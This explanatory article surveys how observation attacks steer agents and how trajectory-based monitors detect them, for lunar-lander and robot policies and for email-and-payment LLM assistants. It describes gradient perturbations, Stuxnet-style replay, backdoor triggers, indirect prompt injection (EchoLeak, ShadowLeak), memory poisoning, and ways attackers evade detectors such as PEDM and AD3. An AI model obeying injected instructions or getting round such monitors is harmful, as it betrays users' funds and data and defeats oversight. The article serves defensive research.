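# Detecting Manipulated Observations in Running Agents from Anomalies in Their Trajectories

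## Agents, observations and the ways observations are falsified

An agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action. The information it receives at one step is an observation, such as a sensor reading, a camera frame, or the text that a software tool returns. Since the agent acts on its observations, anyone who can falsify them can steer it. Such an observation attack does not change the agent's code, its learned parameters (the weights) or its user's instructions, so inspecting the agent does not reveal the attack.

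The agents considered here are control policies, which steer machines or game characters, and assistants built on language models. A monitor, or detector, is a separate program that runs alongside the agent and raises an alarm. Some monitors read the trajectory, the ordered record of observations and actions in one run. Others read signals from inside the agent's model, such as how much each part of the input contributed to a decision. Most compute an anomaly score, a number that grows as a step or trajectory departs from normal behaviour, and raise the alarm when the score passes a threshold.

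### A lander and an assistant

In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a simulator that researchers use to test control methods, an agent tries to land a small craft on a landing pad. At each step the agent receives eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for tilt and rate of turn, and two flags that record whether each leg touches the ground. It then picks one of four actions: fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing. The simulator computes the craft's next state, and the agent receives eight new numbers. The rule that links the current state and the chosen action to the next state is called the transition dynamics. For the lander, this rule describes the effects of gravity, thrust and momentum.

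The simulator also awards the agent points for nearing the pad, slowing down and staying upright, and deducts a fraction of a point for each frame in which an engine fires. A safe landing adds 100 points, a crash subtracts 100, and a flight that scores at least 200 counts as a solution. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on rewards like these. The agent tries actions, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the agent's policy, the mapping from observations to actions, to increase the total reward.

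The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) explains that in most real applications an agent may not have access to the complete state of the world. It has observations, which may differ from the state. The lander has a true height and a reported height, and an observation attack changes only the reported one. The attack therefore affects the lander's flight only if the false number leads the policy to a different action. An attack on the dynamics, such as tampering with an engine, affects the flight directly.

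The other example is an assistant that reads email and makes payments. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools, which are functions such as searching the inbox or sending money. The model reasons in writing about the task, requests a tool call and receives the result as its next observation. It repeats this cycle until it concludes that the task is done. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test environment for such agents, with simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat accounts. In one of its tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent opens the file, finds the amount and the account number, and makes the transfer.

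The lander's trajectory is a table of perhaps several hundred rows, while the assistant's may hold only a handful of tool calls with long stretches of text between them. A monitor can check the lander's observations against the laws of motion. It has much less to check the assistant's observations against, because no such laws govern what the next email will contain.

### How attackers falsify observations

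The oldest line of research concerns very small changes. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, first studied them on trained policies, using four Atari games and three training algorithms. Their attacker works within a budget, ε, which limits how far the false observation x′ may lie from the true one x. In the simplest version no pixel may change by more than ε:

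x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J measures how far the policy's output lies from the action it would otherwise rank highest, and the gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases J. The attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases J. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more, although a change that small disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8 bits. The attacker must control the channel between camera and policy, and the attack is strongest when the attacker also knows the network's weights. Perturbations computed on a separately trained network also lowered scores, but usually by less. A monitor receives the perturbed image and has no clean copy for comparison.

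An attacker can also concentrate the same perturbation budget on a few pixels. In Pong, the most harmful change of this type added a fake ball below the real one. Other attacks have no size limit and replace the readings altogether. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and played them back in a loop during the attack, so the control room's screens showed a healthy plant. A monitor facing such a replay receives genuine readings from an earlier time. Stuxnet also altered the controller's own program, which a pure observation attack does not do.

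Some attackers start earlier, by training a backdoor into the policy. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the observations. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of a frame, from sequential triggers, which unfold over several steps and may consist only of an opponent's moves. It assumes that the attacker fully controls training and that the defender receives only the finished policy and cannot practically retrain it. Once the policy is in use, the attacker needs only to place the trigger where the agent will observe it. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this outside simulation, using printed patches to activate a backdoor in a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Only the placing of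 the trigger fits the definition of an observation attack, because the attacker has already corrupted the weights during training. A monitor that checks the sensors is unlikely to detect such a patch, because the patch is physically present and the camera records it correctly.

Indirect prompt injection is the main method used against language-model agents. The attacker plants an instruction in content that the agent will retrieve, hoping that the model will obey it as if the user had given it. This is possible because, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. One of the planted instructions in their banking tests is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attacker controls only the planted text, not the model, the tools or the user's request. The monitor can read that text in full, which is a large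 advantage over the case of the perturbed image, but it has to tell a malicious instruction from the many legitimate ones in bills and emails.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that such an attack could work on a production system. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from the disclosure by the security company Aim Security. The attacker sent an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, the system retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model followed the email's instructions. Confidential material ended up in a web address that the employee's software loaded automatically. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions because it was worded like an ordinary request to a human reader. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers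 in May, and it became public in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

A monitor's location also affects what it can detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it had access to a user's Gmail account. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left from the provider's servers, so security software on the user's computer could have missed it.

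Injected text can also outlast the session in which the agent reads it, because many assistants now keep a memory of facts about the user and consult it in later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who controls one document but cannot access the assistant's memory. For the attack to succeed, the assistant must store a false memory while it processes the document, retrieve that memory in a later conversation, and act on it. The false memory might be that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8 percent of the planted memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 in the set aimed at the agent's actions. In the later conversation, the false memory looks like any other entry, and the record no longer includes the document that produced it, so a monitor that reads one run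 at a time cannot trace the entry to its source.

### Why a sequence can reveal what a single observation does not

To go undetected, a false observation has to fit the actions and observations that came before it. If the lander's main engine has fired for ten steps and the reported rate of descent has not changed, something is wrong, even though each reading looks normal on its own. The attacker's task also gets harder with time, because the real craft keeps moving and its actual state gets further from the one in the falsified readings.

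*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) measured this effect in power-grid control. Each false observation was very close to the true one, but the jumps between consecutive false observations were larger than those between the true ones. The effect was faint, since 97.6 percent of the jumps still fell within the range found in the original data.

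How easily a detector can find falsified observations in a sequence depends on what the falsification disturbs. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) altered recorded flights of the lunar lander and scored eight detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked (here, faulty) case receives a higher anomaly score than a random clean one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The best score was 0.999 when they shuffled some of the readings in time, which left each instrument's values plausible but in the wrong order, and only 0.697 when they replaced each observation with a real one from up to ten steps earlier. Each delayed observation accurately describes a recent moment, and consecutive ones still follow one another correctly, so they conflict only with the agent's current actions.

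Attackers are also constrained by their need to change what the agent does. A false camera frame achieves nothing unless it pushes the policy towards an action it would not otherwise have taken. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) rests on this argument. Likewise, a hijacked assistant must eventually do something for the attacker, such as pay an account that the user never mentioned, and that payment appears in the trajectory however innocent the planted text looks.

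Neither constraint always holds. If the attacker changes only the account number on a bill, the assistant opens the file and pays as it would have anyway, and only one argument of one tool call is wrong. An attacker with no budget limit may generate whole sequences of observations that imitate normal data.

### What counts as detection

An attack can be present without succeeding. In an experiment, the researchers know that an injection was present because they put it there. To find out whether it worked, AgentDojo checks the simulated accounts afterwards, for example to see whether an email was sent or money was moved, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A low rate can reflect a model's lack of ability rather than good security. Debenedetti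 and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting the injected instruction. They also record separately whether the agent completed the user's task, because an agent that resists an attack can still fail at what the user asked it to do.

An agent may also face an unfamiliar situation when there is no attacker. For example, the lunar lander simulator has an optional wind, and a policy trained in still air will receive unusual but accurate observations when the wind is switched on. All the anomalies that Mittag and colleagues tested were sensor faults or changes in the physics, with no attacker involved. A detector's success on them shows that it can recognise unusual flights, but does not show that it can recognise attacks.

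The following invented counts, for 1,100 flights of the lander, keep these matters apart. The attacker's goal is to make the craft crash.

| Flights | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, still air | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Clean, strong wind | 41 | 59 | 100 |
| Attacked, landed safely | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Attacked, crashed | 18 | 12 | 30 |

The false-positive rate is the share of clean flights that the detector flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5 percent. The rate is 1 percent in still air and 41 percent in wind. Recall is the share of attacked flights that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, but it flagged only 18 of the 30 in which the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is therefore 30 percent, and the detector can lower it only if an alarm stops the flight. One in eleven of these flights was attacked. If attacks were much rarer, most alarms would be false.

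A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean cases, so it raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how one will behave in use. The best detector in the lander tests of Mittag and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.874, but it flagged 38 percent of clean steps when the threshold was low enough to catch 95 percent of anomalous ones. The unit of counting also matters, since a false-positive rate of 1 percent per step means about five false alarms in a flight of 500 steps.

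AUROC does not measure detection delay, the number of steps between the start of an attack and the alarm. The same detector, at the much stricter threshold that came with it, took an average of 272 of the 334 steps that remained after the anomaly began, counting flights without an alarm as 334. How much delay is tolerable depends on the agent. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the effects of an attack on a control policy may take several steps to emerge, which can leave time to intervene. For the assistant with access to a bank account, an alarm one step after the transfer comes too late to prevent it.

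## Monitors that predict the next observation

Most machines steered by a control policy move predictably from one step to the next. A monitor can learn that regularity from clean runs, predict each new observation, and treat a large error as a sign that something has changed. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, call this "anomaly detection by prediction failure". Its main attraction is that the monitor can be trained without examples of attacks. Some related detectors learn what a normal stretch of readings looks like, without predicting anything.

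### Scoring a single step

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), the detector that later studies most often use for comparison. The details below follow the version Mittag and colleagues built for their lander tests.

The defender first runs the trained policy in clean conditions and records each state s, the action a that the policy took, and the state that followed. "State" here means the reported readings, since the monitor has no access to the true ones. Several neural networks then learn the distribution

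p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

which gives the probability of each possible next state after the current state and action. Each network outputs a best guess and a spread, so it can represent the fact that some moments, such as a leg touching the ground, are harder to predict than others. Using several networks, called an ensemble, makes the monitor less dependent on the errors of any one of them.

While the agent runs, each of the M networks draws K random predictions ŝ of the next state. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the reported next state and the closest prediction:

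zₜ = min over all M × K predictions of ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁‖²

Suppose the networks predict vertical speeds of −0.50, −0.47 and −0.52 for the lander. A reported speed of −0.46 differs from the closest prediction by 0.01, which is squared to give a score of 0.0001. A reported speed of −0.20 differs by 0.27 and scores 0.0729. A step therefore gets a high score only if all the predictions are far from the reported speed.

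The defender sets the threshold at the highest score among clean steps that the networks did not train on, so none of those steps would raise an alarm.

Because the prediction depends on the action, PEDM can detect when the main engine fires but the reported rate of descent does not change. But it checks only one step at a time. If an attacker adds a constant to the reported height, the reported height jumps once, but every later change in it is correct. In free flight the craft's motion does not depend on its height, so the prediction errors soon return to about their normal size. An attacker who introduces the error gradually also avoids the first jump.

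An agent can perform badly because the environment has changed or because it has reached a state it rarely met in training. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) argues that PEDM-style detection cannot identify the second cause. The paper's detector also learns the transitions, but sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses the ranking of held-out clean scores to limit the rate of false alarms. This limit holds only while clean conditions in use resemble those in the calibration data.

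### Adding up small deviations

A threshold on single scores ignores a long run of scores that are all slightly too high. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of them:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the score at step t, ν is the average score in clean runs, and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The total grows when a score exceeds ν + k, shrinks when a score falls below it, and never drops below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

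In the following invented run, ν is 1.0, k is 0.2, the threshold is 1.5, and an attack begins at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The alarm comes at step 9, four steps after the attack began. If the largest score in the clean calibration data had been 2.0, a PEDM-style threshold would have missed this attack. A single clean score of 2.0 would add only 0.8 to the total, and a few ordinary steps would bring it back to zero. However, an attack that raises the average score by less than the allowance k will rarely trigger an alarm. There is also a theoretical lower limit on the delay for a given rate of false alarms.

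*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) combined PEDM with CUSUM and set the threshold so that about 1 percent of clean runs would raise an alarm. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the combination detected five kinds of severe fault after an average of 1.1 to 2.9 steps. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, PEDM's scores separated faulty steps from clean ones almost perfectly for four of the five severe faults, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, but for three of those four the alarm took more than 190 steps on average, in runs of about 200. Adding up the scores therefore does not reliably prevent late alarms.

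### Looking at longer stretches

Real sensor faults often persist, as when a smudge on a camera lens distorts every frame in a similar way. To imitate this, Nasvytis and colleagues trained policies on observations whose random noise was independent at each step. At a random moment in each test run, they switched to equally strong noise that partly carried over from earlier steps. A one-step predictor has little to detect after the switch, because each transition looks about as noisy as before. PEDM's AUROC in Cartpole was between 0.51 and 0.62.

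Their own detector, DEXTER, computes a large set of statistics on the last ten values of each reading instead of making predictions. These include the median, the number of peaks, and how strongly each value resembles the one before. A separate isolation forest scores the statistics for each reading, and DEXTER averages the scores. An isolation forest splits the data at random values until each point stands alone. Unusual points need fewer splits, so they get higher anomaly scores. On the same Cartpole tests, DEXTER reached 0.81 to 0.93.

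For severe faults in Cartpole, however, PEDM outperformed DEXTER, scoring 0.90 to 1.00 against 0.55 to 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to the longer window that DEXTER needs, and suggest running both detectors together. DEXTER also has two limitations that matter for observation attacks. It ignores the agent's actions, and it examines each reading separately, so it cannot detect inconsistent readings from two instruments if each instrument's readings look normal on their own.

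DEXTER's hundreds of statistics may not be necessary. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the isolation forests and reduced the 794 statistics for each reading to two. One is the average over the window. The other measures how close the latest value is to the earlier ones:

similarity = s · exp(−d / σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier value in the window, and s and σ are settings that control the sensitivity. Training took about 2 seconds, against 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. With correlated sensor noise DEEDEE reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.96, roughly level with DEXTER overall and clearly better on some of the Reacher tests. The text of the paper claims a win over PEDM in all 12 of these tests, but its own table has PEDM ahead in one of them, by 0.87 to 0.82. PEDM also did better on four of the five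 severe faults in Reacher.

DEEDEE detects a change in how noise is correlated over time, which is surprising because neither of its statistics depends on the order of the earlier values in the window. Aljaafari and colleagues leave open whether DEEDEE can distinguish one pattern of noise from another or mainly responds to the presence of noise. An attacker also has only two statistics per reading to keep normal.

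Danesh and Fern also use prediction, but with a recurrent network whose memory carries information forward from all earlier observations. The network predicts a distribution for each reading, either one step ahead or, by feeding its predictions back into itself, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The anomaly score is the average distance between the actual observation and 40 sampled predictions, eight from each of five networks. In Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, adding memory raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89. Predicting further ahead helped detect slow sensor drift, because a small error has more time to grow, but it made sudden sensor failures harder to detect.

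Danesh and Fern tested this on seven simulators, with 10,000 clean runs for each. They fed the false readings to the policy during the run, so the agent acted on them as it would in an attack. On the lunar lander, the AUROC averaged 0.86 over all the anomalies, and a CUSUM alarm followed within about five to seven steps. But the monitor flagged 7 to 8 percent of clean steps, or 35 to 40 in a 500-step flight. Danesh and Fern consider such rates too high for practical use and call for reducing them by orders of magnitude.

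### Nine faults on one lander

These studies' figures are hard to compare because their simulators, faults and thresholds differ. *OOD-RL-Bench*, which Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, runs eight detectors through the same tests. A single trained policy, which averages about 230 points per flight, flies the lander throughout. The detectors learn from 30 clean flights of up to 500 steps. Each of nine anomalies appears in 20 test flights, always starting at step 166.

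Two of the detectors are PEDM and a time-series detector that works on the same principle as DEXTER. Kernel density estimation measures how rare a set of readings was in clean flights, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far the readings lie from the clean average, allowing for their normal spread. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the readings, on the assumption that it will reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly. The others measure how much several predictive networks disagree, how quickly the flight diverges from similar clean flights (Lyapunov divergence), and the running total of small deviations (CUSUM).

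The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each anomaly, along with that detector's average delay. A flight without an alarm again counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings dropping to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
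| Sudden shift in the level and spread of readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings up to ten steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Engine stuck on one action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Movements enlarged gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

Crude damage to the readings is easy to find. The row for delayed readings is more relevant to observation attacks, since a delay resembles Stuxnet's replay. The time-series detector, which found noise well, scored only 0.533 on delayed readings. PEDM did better because it takes the agent's actions into account, but its score of 0.697 is still weak. If a plant runs in a steady state and its controller keeps repeating the same actions, a replay would not conflict with those actions.

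PEDM scored just 0.636 when movements were enlarged only while the main engine fired, and it never raised an alarm in 20 flights. This result is more surprising, because Mittag and colleagues expected a detector that takes account of actions to get a clear signal each time the engine fired.

The size of a disturbance also affects how well PEDM detects it. Its AUROC was 0.927 when the craft moved 2.2 times as far as it should at every step, but only 0.608 when the craft moved 1.15 times as far.

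PEDM had the highest average over the nine anomalies, 0.874, followed by the time-series detector with 0.839 and kernel density estimation with 0.730. CUSUM came last with 0.495, no better than chance, and did not lead even on the gradual change, for which it seemed best suited. Nasvytis and colleagues got fast alarms from CUSUM in Cartpole, but there it accumulated PEDM's prediction errors. The two results are compatible because CUSUM is a way of accumulating evidence, and its usefulness depends on the score that goes into it.

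### Ranking well and alarming in time

PEDM had the longest average delay of the eight detectors, 272 steps, despite its high AUROC. AUROC depends only on how faulty steps rank against clean ones, but PEDM raises an alarm only when a step scores above its threshold, the highest score among all the held-out clean steps.

Suppose that clean steps usually score about 1, but one hard landing in the calibration data scored 10 and pushed the alarm threshold above 3. If every step during a fault scores 3, almost every faulty step outranks almost every clean one, so the AUROC is close to 1, but the monitor never raises an alarm. Mittag and colleagues attribute PEDM's delays to this problem, because its scores during a fault often exceeded the clean scores from the same moment but stayed below the threshold until late in the flight. When every movement was enlarged, the time-series detector had a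 slightly lower AUROC than PEDM (0.899 against 0.927) but raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297, so it would be the better choice for most uses.

A short detection delay can also be misleading, because delay is informative only together with the false-positive rate at the same threshold. On delayed readings, the time-series detector was the fastest of the eight, averaging 73 steps, but its scores barely distinguished those flights from clean ones. Many of its alarms would probably have occurred without any fault.

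AUROC has another weakness when the anomaly always comes in the later part of a run. A normal flight changes over time as the craft falls, slows down, and comes to rest on the ground. If an evaluator compares the steps after a fault begins with the steps before it, any number that rises during a normal flight will look like a good anomaly score. Mittag and colleagues therefore paired each faulty flight with a clean one from the same starting conditions and compared scores from the same time steps.

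Lyapunov divergence had an AUROC of 0.901 under the usual comparison, among the best, but this fell to 0.539 when steps were compared at matched times. PEDM fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874. Mittag and colleagues also took clean flights and labelled every step after step 166 as faulty. Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812 even though no fault had occurred, because it was distinguishing late steps from early ones.

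Danesh and Fern, as well as Nasvytis and colleagues, compared later steps with earlier ones in the same run, so some of the AUROCs they report may be too high, especially in tasks like landing, where a normal run passes through distinct phases. They started their anomalies at random times, which reduces this bias but does not remove it, because the anomalous steps still come later on average.

The lander tests cover only one small simulator and one policy. Mittag and colleagues also edited the sensor anomalies into recordings of finished flights, so the policy never reacted to the false readings. In a real attack, the policy would react and the craft would leave its normal path, which might make the attack easier or harder to detect. Most importantly, an attacker, unlike a fault, can choose which readings to change and when, and can even optimise the changes against a detector such as PEDM.

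### Tests with actual attacks

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) tested their monitor against attacks on five simulated robots, with between 11 and 376 readings each. The attacks computed small perturbations in four ways. One pushes the policy's action as far as possible from its normal choice, and another uses a second policy that has learned to make the robot fail.

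Their detector is a recurrent autoencoder trained to reconstruct clean sequences of observations. It flags an observation if any reading differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. A second network, the denoiser, then estimates the true observation, and the policy acts on that estimate. Xiong and colleagues trained the denoiser by applying two of the four attacks to recorded data, so they didn't have to attack a robot while it was running.

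The detector caught more than 96 percent of the attacked observations for every robot and attack, and flagged at most 5 percent of observations in clean runs. A false alarm does little harm in this design because it only makes the policy act on an estimate for one step. Without attacks, the defended robots kept between 91 and 100 percent of their normal reward.

The defence's benefit under attack was large but uneven. In the best cases it restored most of the lost performance. One policy for HalfCheetah, a running robot, earned 1,017 points under the strongest attack without the defence and 8,174 with it, compared with 8,935 with no attack. One policy for the walking robot Walker2d recovered only to 1,393, about a third of its usual 3,980. Even a defence that catches nearly every false observation therefore needs accurate replacements to restore performance.

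Xiong and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, so that it could try to fool the detector and the policy together. The largest drop in reward compared with the simpler attacks was 28 percent. In 23 of the 40 combinations of policy and attack, the robot did better against the informed attacker, in one case by 63 percent. Xiong and colleagues see this as a sign that fooling both at once is hard. But an informed attacker could always have used the simpler attack, so these results also mean that the search for a good adaptive attack often failed. The true worst-case reward may be considerably lower than reported.

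One reason for the high detection rates may be that common attack methods perturb each observation separately. The power-grid study *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* examined this. Its agent charges and discharges a building's battery, using real weather and consumption data. The attacker could change most readings by no more than 3 percent of their range, yet this raised electricity consumption by nearly 10 percent.

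The researchers then tested whether the false observations were plausible as a group, using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test that estimates whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. For a baseline, they randomly split a clean year of hourly observations into two halves, 100 times. The false observations resembled the true ones more closely than the two halves resembled each other in any of the splits, so they looked normal by this standard. But when the researchers applied the same test to the size of the changes from one hour to the next, it clearly separated the false observations from the true ones.

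This was a best case for the defender. The test compared a full year of false readings with the true readings for the same year. A real defender would not have those true readings and would have to use past data, which can differ from current readings even without an attack because weather and consumption habits change. The test was also applied to a large set of observations as a whole, while an attacker might need only a few false readings to cause a dangerous spike in demand. Finally, the clue exists because the attack did not try to keep consecutive readings consistent, which a more careful attacker could do.

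## Monitors that watch the policy's response: actions, activations and feature importance

A perturbation can be too small for a monitor to find in the observations and still change what the agent does. Some monitors therefore check the actions the policy chooses, the activations inside its network, or how much each part of the input contributed to a decision.

Monitoring the policy's response cannot catch every false observation. Suppose an attacker under-reports the lander's speed of descent. The policy fires the main engine less, which is the right response to the reported speed, so its actions and internal activity look much as they would in a clean flight. A monitor that predicts the next reading, such as PEDM, is more likely to catch this attack, because the reported height drops faster than the reported speed allows. Response monitors are better suited to inputs that confuse the network,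 such as small perturbations and backdoor triggers.

### Running the policy on a predicted frame

An early monitor of this kind dates from 2017. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* describes a network that predicts the current frame of an Atari game from earlier frames and the agent's actions. At each step the monitor runs the policy twice, once on the observed frame xₜ and once on the predicted frame x̂ₜ. Each run gives a probability for every available action a, and the anomaly score is the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

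score = Σₐ |π(a | xₜ) − π(a | x̂ₜ)|

If the policy gives "up" and "down" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the predicted frame, but 0.1 and 0.9 on the observed one, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. Errors in the predicted frame matter only if they change the policy's action probabilities. The method assumes that a perturbation designed to fool the policy has little effect on the frame predictor, even when the earlier frames are perturbed too.

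The researchers tested the monitor on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man, with three ways of computing the perturbation. On average the attacker perturbed half of the frames, by at most 0.003 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor generally outperformed three detectors that examine one image at a time. The test counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, which suits the monitor because its score measures that change.

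After an alarm, the agent can act on the predicted frame instead of the observed one. In the 2017 tests, this preserved much of the agent's score even when the attacker perturbed most frames, and it worked better than choosing a random action. But it requires an accurate predictor, and street traffic is much harder to predict than an Atari game. The tests used a predictor trained on a million frames per game, and in Pong the less accurate versions were also worse at detecting attacks.

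Four years later, Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, reimplemented visual foresight and tested it against five attacks, four of which reuse one perturbation across many frames. An attacker can compute such a universal perturbation in advance and add it to each new frame in a fraction of a millisecond. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, each of the five attacks lowered an undefended agent's score from 21 to about −20 with perturbations limited to 0.01 per pixel. Visual foresight restored the score to 21 against the attack that computes a new perturbation for each frame. Against the other four, the defended agent scored about 0 in two cases and about −20 in two.

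One possible explanation is that the predictor learns to copy whatever stays the same between frames, including the attacker's pattern, but the study does not test this. These attacks were not even designed to evade visual foresight, so its success in 2017 depended heavily on which attacks the researchers chose.

### Counting which action follows which

Tekgul and Marchal's Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3) uses only the agent's actions, not its observations. An agent that has just moved left, for example, may be likely to move left again. These probabilities are similar from one game to the next, but an attack that forces wrong moves changes them.

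The defender first runs the agent through 12 clean games and counts how often each action follows each other action. Another 24 clean games provide the threshold. During use, AD3 keeps the same counts for the current game and compares them with the learned ones by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given previous action, it is

D = Σₐ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

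where p(a) is how often action a came next in the current game, as a share, and q(a) is the same share in the clean games. D is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose a hypothetical agent has two actions, left and right. It repeats its previous action 90 percent of the time in clean games and 60 percent of the time under a constant attack. Under attack, D = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555, or about 0.31.

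| Current game | Repeats its last action | Switches | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Attacked at every step | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.311 |
| Attacked at one step in ten | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| Clean, after only two moves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.511 |

In all these games the agent may go left half the time and right half the time, so a monitor that only counted lefts and rights would miss both attacks. If the threshold is the highest divergence in the clean games, say 0.01, the constant attack is well above it, but the occasional one stays below. Attacking a tenth as often reduces the divergence by a factor of more than 60, because for small changes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change.

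The last row shows why AD3 cannot be used at the start of a game. The shares are unreliable after so few moves, and the divergence is high even without an attack. In Pong, AD3 therefore skips the first 400 steps, about 27 seconds of play, which sets a minimum for its detection delay.

Tekgul and Marchal tested AD3 on three games, with agents from three training algorithms and five attacks, running ten episodes for each combination. In Pong, its recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) were perfect in all 15 combinations. In Freeway, both were perfect in 12 of 15. In the other three Freeway combinations, recall was 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 because the attacks changed few of the agent's actions, in some episodes only 20 to 30 percent. At least some of these missed attacks lowered the agent's score only slightly.

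Breakout was harder because an attacked game could end after 112 steps, before the counts had settled. AD3 therefore had to start checking for attacks after 60 steps. For one of the three agents, AD3's precision was 0.7 against four of the attacks, and both precision and recall were 0.2 against the fifth. Tekgul and Marchal chose AD3's settings for each game and agent by searching for the best balance of precision and recall. That search requires examples of attacks, which a defender may not have.

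They also warn that AD3 assumes the attack continues throughout the game. An attacker who knows this can perturb fewer steps, doing somewhat less damage, or attack only at the few steps that matter most.

### Scoring the action at each step

BehaviorGuard, the backdoor detector that Yu and colleagues published in 2026, scores single steps and so does not have to wait for counts to settle. It reads the probability pₐ that the policy gives to each action, and measures how far these lie from their average μₐ in clean runs, relative to their normal spread σₐ:

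score = ½ Σₐ ((pₐ − μₐ) / σₐ)²

Suppose the only actions are "left" and "right", and the probability of "left" averages 0.9 with a spread of 0.05. A step where that probability is 0.7 scores 16. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the clean scores, so about one clean step in twenty exceeds it. BehaviorGuard intervenes only after several high scores in a row, to avoid reacting to isolated steps.

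The formula works poorly when a policy is decisive. Suppose a policy is certain of "left" in half of all situations and certain of "right" in the other half. The average and spread for each action are then both 0.5, so every confident choice scores 1, whether or not it suits the situation.

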